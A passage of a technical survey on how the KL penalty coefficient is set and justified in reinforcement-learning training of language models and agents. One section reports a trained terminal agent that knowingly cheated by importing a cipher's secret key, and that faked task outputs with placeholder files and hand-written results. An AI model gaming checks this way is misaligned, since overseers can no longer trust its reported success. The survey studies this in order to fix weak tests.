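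| 2026 | Ivison and colleagues | none | — | — | up to 65,536 per episode | automated tests |
| 2026 | Pu and colleagues, applications | 0.0001 | constant | loss | up to about 32,000 per episode | automated tests |
| 2026 | Pu and colleagues, software repair | 0.01 | constant | loss | up to about 36,000 per episode | automated tests |

### Why the β values are not comparable

Some papers use β for something other than the KL coefficient. *GLM-5* uses β = 2 to set the range of a filter, which drops a token from the loss if its probabilities under the training software and the sampling software differ by more than a factor of two. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* also uses β for the upper end of such a range. Copying GLM-5's β into a KL penalty would give a coefficient of 2, which performed poorly for InstructGPT.

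When β is the coefficient on a KL penalty, its effect depends on the reward's units. Ziegler and colleagues measured reward in standard deviations, InstructGPT's reward was in log odds of preference, and automatic checkers usually give 0 or 1, or −1 or 1. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the effective β varies from one problem to the next.

That division can offset a penalty almost completely. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, small language models trained with both the division and a penalty of β = 1 needed about the same number of groups containing a successful attempt to learn as models trained with neither. This is probably because the division enlarges the advantage of a rare success enough to outweigh the penalty.

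Reply length matters as much as reward scale. The table roughly compares the three recipes that give enough detail, using the earlier example of a style shift that adds 0.01 nats per token. The figures for the agents use an assumed success rate of 50% on each task, which makes the effective β about half the nominal one.

| Recipe | Effective β | Tokens | Total drift | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
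| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 88 | 0.88 nats | 0.018 |
| Pu and colleagues, applications | 0.00005 | 32,000 | 320 nats | 0.016 |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | 0.005 | 36,000 | 360 nats | 1.8 |

The nominal β for the application agent is 200 times smaller than InstructGPT's, yet the same shift in style incurs nearly the same penalty. But InstructGPT's penalty is in log odds of preference, while the agent's is a share of the reward for solving a task. InstructGPT's length of 88 tokens is also an average, taken over the answers that labelers wrote for customers' prompts, while the agents' lengths are maximums that probably include text from the environment, which the penalty excludes.

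For software repair, a shift this large would incur a KL penalty larger than the reward for solving the task. The trained agent therefore probably drifted much less per token, or wrote far fewer than 36,000 tokens itself. The two recipes from Pu and colleagues use β values that differ a hundredfold, although their episode lengths and rewards are similar, so a nominal β is not very informative even within one paper.

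### The case for removing the penalty

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning long reasoning, because such a model can diverge a great deal from its starting point, whereas ordinary RLHF should change a model's behaviour without moving it far. But large drift shows only that a penalty would have an effect, and the paper does not test whether that effect would be harmful. Adding five techniques one at a time raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%, but none of the five steps isolates the KL term.

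Reply length gives the argument more support. Over the full 20,480 tokens, a drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 205 nats. With β at 0.04 and half the answers correct, the penalty would be about four times the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so a coefficient chosen for short replies would block even a mild change of style. At β = 0.0001, the same drift would subtract only 1% of that difference. Length is therefore a reason to make β much smaller, but does not by itself require setting it to zero.

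The optimal policy would not need to move far either. As shown earlier, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts could solve it every time with a drift of 6.9 nats. Real training produces much more drift than that over a long reply, and a penalty slows all of it, including the useful part. *GLM-5* says its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement", but reports no comparison. Removing the term also means that a second model no longer has to be run over every sampled token, a substantial saving for a system like Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

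Lambert gives a different reason for agents. Episodes run to 20 turns or more, the sampling software lags behind the training software, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Training then fails because the policy being trained has drifted from the one that generated the data. A KL penalty towards the initial model does not measure that drift.

### How far checkers can be trusted

A common argument for dropping the penalty is that a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. For this reason, *DAPO* rewards only the correctness of the final answer, and it converts the answers into integers so that a simple rule can compare them reliably.

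This argument does not cover all the recipes without a penalty. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* uses language models to judge replies on general tasks, and trains on these tasks with the same objective as on checkable ones. It scores replies against several alternative rubrics to limit exploitation of the reward. GLM-5's general training stage combines rules, reward models and language-model judges because each has different weaknesses. Both teams rely on better rewards to limit exploitation, which was one purpose of the KL penalty.

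Even automated tests can be weak. Ivison and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to review the 14,601 tasks they had generated for their terminal agents. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to confirm a full solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer or the tests. It found no problem in 7.7%. The model then repaired most of the faulty tasks, and training on the repaired set raised the agent's score from 59.8% to 65.6% on one benchmark and from 27.3% to 29.6% on another.

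The agent trained on the repaired set, with β at 0, still sometimes cheated. In a cryptography task, it imported the cipher's secret key instead of attacking the cipher, after noting in its reasoning that this was cheating. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. These cases come from a light manual check of the test runs, which does not establish how common such behaviour is or whether training caused it.

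A small KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a million attempts under the reference policy and always passes the tests. Using it every time adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence. With the application agent's effective β of 0.00005, that subtracts only 0.0007 from a reward of 1. The effective β would have to exceed 0.07 to deter a model that otherwise fails the task. At that β, the style shift of 0.01 nats per token over 20,000 tokens would subtract 14 times the reward for success. In long episodes, a summed penalty strong enough to block a rare exploit would also block nearly everything else, so repairing the tests is the better remedy.

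### Stability

Pu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for keeping a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to do everyday tasks across nine applications. Training ran for 90 steps on only 90 tasks, and the agent attempted every task 32 times at each step.

The agent learned almost equally fast with and without the penalty for the first half of training. After about step 70, the unpenalised policy concentrated its probability on very few continuations, and its entropy fell to 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the penalised policy. Its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the penalised policy reached 87.3%. On the test tasks, removing the penalty lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points. These results come from one run per setting.

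The timing suggests why a β of 0.0001 could matter so much. Late in training, the agent solved most tasks on all 32 attempts. On those tasks, only the penalty still contributed to the gradient, so even a small penalty can have a visible effect.

Ivison and colleagues found the opposite for their terminal agents, which earned less reward with a small penalty. Differences between the two projects could explain this. Ivison and colleagues' code discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward, so no group is trained on the penalty alone. Their agents also see more new tasks. Training for 500 steps with 8 tasks each uses less than a third of the 13,565 tasks in the set, not counting discarded groups, while the AppWorld agent returned to each task 90 times. Pu and colleagues argue that recipes with plenty of fresh data can drop the penalty.

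The AppWorld experiments also support Lambert's emphasis on drift from the sampling policy. Splitting each batch into two updates, so that the second used data from a slightly outdated policy, lowered the success rate by 17.4 points. That is more than twice the effect of removing the KL penalty.

A fixed reference may not be necessary for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, with no supervised model to use as a reference. It instead penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the current data, with β at 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end, and its error rose during training.

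Some instability has causes that a KL penalty doesn't address. During GLM-5's training, performance fell sharply within a few steps and entropy dropped because an operation in the model's attention mechanism could select different earlier tokens each time it ran on the same input. A slower, deterministic version solved the problem. Ivison and colleagues found that training could collapse at 300 steps or run smoothly to 1,000 depending on whether they reduced noise from the software environments their agents worked in. When a penalty reduces collapses, trainers should therefore check for faults like these before concluding that the policy needs to be kept close to the reference model.

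### Forgetting and RL's Razor

Another reason to keep a penalty is that without one, a model may lose abilities that the current reward does not measure. At β = 0 the training objective does not include the base model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

Where training ends up depends on the data as well as the objective. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert summarises, argues that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, favours solutions close to the original policy in KL divergence. At the same performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning drifted less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning and forgot less of what they could do before. Drift, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Further tests traced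 the advantage to on-policy data.

A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose the reference policy ρ answers a problem correctly with probability p, and let ρ₊ be the same policy restricted to its correct answers. For any policy π that is always correct,

KL(π‖ρ) = ln(1/p) + KL(π‖ρ₊).

The closest policy that is always correct is therefore ρ₊. Reinforcement learning that raised the probability of all correct samples by the same factor would move the policy straight towards ρ₊. Supervised fine-tuning moves it towards the way the writers of the training examples answer, and their correct answers may be very unlikely under ρ.

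Lambert also cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a visual navigation task. They trained models with one set of direction words, such as "north" and "east", and tested them with another, such as "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

These results weaken the case for an explicit penalty but leave several gaps. They show that reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning, but not that the drift stays small over thousands of updates. The bias towards nearby solutions also depends on fresh samples from the current policy, and asynchronous agent training uses older ones. Staying close to the starting policy also doesn't help if the reward is wrong, because the nearest high-scoring policy may be one that exploits the reward's errors.

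*RL's Razor* relates forgetting to KL(ρ‖π), but RLHF runs usually log an estimate of the opposite direction, KL(π‖ρ), which barely rises when the policy abandons something the reference model did. Pu and colleagues use a k3 penalty in the loss. This in effect reduces KL(ρ‖π), so it may protect old abilities better than one would expect from its logged value.

GLM-5's training shows that forgetting remains a practical problem. Its developers trained the model in successive stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, and describe a cumulative loss of earlier skills. They added a last stage to recover them, in which the final models from the earlier stages act as teachers. The advantage of each token in that stage is

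log [π_teacher(yₜ|sₜ) / π(yₜ|sₜ)].

The average of this over the model's own samples is the negative KL divergence from the teacher at that position. GLM-5's developers thus removed the KL term from the reasoning objective and later made a KL divergence the whole objective of another stage. That stage keeps the model close to the trained specialists instead of the initial model, so it preserves what reinforcement learning has added. A penalty towards the initial model would have worked against those changes.

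### What limits drift when β is zero

Without a penalty, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the weights move. AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. Ivison and colleagues train for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so each weight can move by about 0.0005. Pu and colleagues train for 90 steps at three times that rate, which allows about 0.00027. No general formula converts these distances into nats of KL divergence, because the output is much more sensitive to some weights than to others.

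PPO's clipping limits drift within each round. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. On five simulated robot tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves. But this implicit penalty, like clipping, resets to zero after each round.

Clipping permits a large total drift on long replies, even within one round. *DAPO* raised the upper limit on a token's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 because the 1.2 limit restricted increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and reduced variety. A ratio of 1.28 is a log-ratio of 0.25 nats. If every token in a 20,480-token reply reached it, the reply's log-ratio would be about 5,000 nats after a single round. Real updates stay far below this for reasons other than clipping.

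Clipping has no effect in some recipes. Pu and colleagues make one update per batch, so the policy being updated is the same one that generated the data. The probability ratio is therefore always exactly 1, which is within the clipping limits.

The agent recipes use masks tied to the sampling policy. A mask removes a token from the update when the current policy and the sampling policy disagree too much about it:

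- GLM-5's agent training ignores tokens whose probability ratio falls outside a set range. It also discards whole episodes if the oldest model version that contributed to them is too many updates out of date.
- Kimi K2.5 ignores tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a range, whether their advantage is positive or negative. It adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the previous one, which behaves like a KL penalty for small changes but moves along with the policy.
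- DPPO, the method that Ivison and colleagues use, compares absolute probabilities. It ignores a token if its estimate of the difference between the two policies exceeds 0.1.

DPPO's rule allows larger relative increases in the probability of rare tokens than a ratio limit would. If the estimate uses only the sampled token's probability, a rise from 0.001% to 9% stays within the threshold, although it adds 9.1 nats to the log-ratio of any reply that contains the token. The rule suits its purpose, since ratios for very unlikely tokens are noisy and would trigger a ratio limit too often, but it was not designed to keep the whole reply probable under an earlier model.

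The reward can also stop driving drift. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability P, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − Pⁿ − (1 − P)ⁿ.

At a 99% success rate, only 27% of groups of 32 attempts contain both successes and failures, so the reward has less effect on the policy as it improves. This may help explain a public training run that Lambert shows, which trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on verifiable rewards with β set to 0. Over about a million episodes, the model's reward climbed while its KL from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated without a clear trend.

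*DAPO* and Ivison et al. weaken this natural brake by discarding groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, then sampling until the batch is full. On an easy set of tasks, the terminal agents eventually had to generate seven times as many attempts as a batch needs. The method makes better use of each update, but it also keeps updating the policy after most tasks are solved.

None of these mechanisms sets a limit on the policy's total distance from the reference policy. Clipping and masks compare the policy with a recent version of itself, which is updated during training. The learning rate and step count limit how far the weights move, but the same amount of movement can change the output a little or a lot. When few groups have mixed rewards, the reward pushes the policy less, but this doesn't pull it back toward the reference. A trainer who wants to know how far the model has moved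 must still keep a copy of the reference policy and measure the divergence, even if β is zero.

### What the recipes leave unsettled

Reply length, reward type and training algorithm changed along with β between 2019 and 2026. Early recipes with learned rewards had short replies, while most recent recipes without a KL penalty combine long replies, checkers and new masks. The table cannot separate the effects of these changes. It also includes only recipes that their developers considered good enough to publish.

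Teams reuse code and settings, so the recipes are not all independent evidence for a particular β. A common value may reflect a library's default or an influential paper. For example, *Target Policy Optimization* uses DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04 for its GRPO baseline, although it measures divergence from a different policy.

Published recipes may also omit details that matter. DAPO's developers first reached 30% on AIME 2024 with GRPO, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same Qwen base model. DAPO's developers suspected that the report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had left out critical parts of the method, and they made the same complaint about OpenAI's o1. Since two nominally similar methods differed by 17 points, a difference of a few points between recipes is poor evidence about β.

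Leading closed laboratories rarely publish their training settings. The table's most recent recipe for a commercial model with private weights is InstructGPT's, from 2022.
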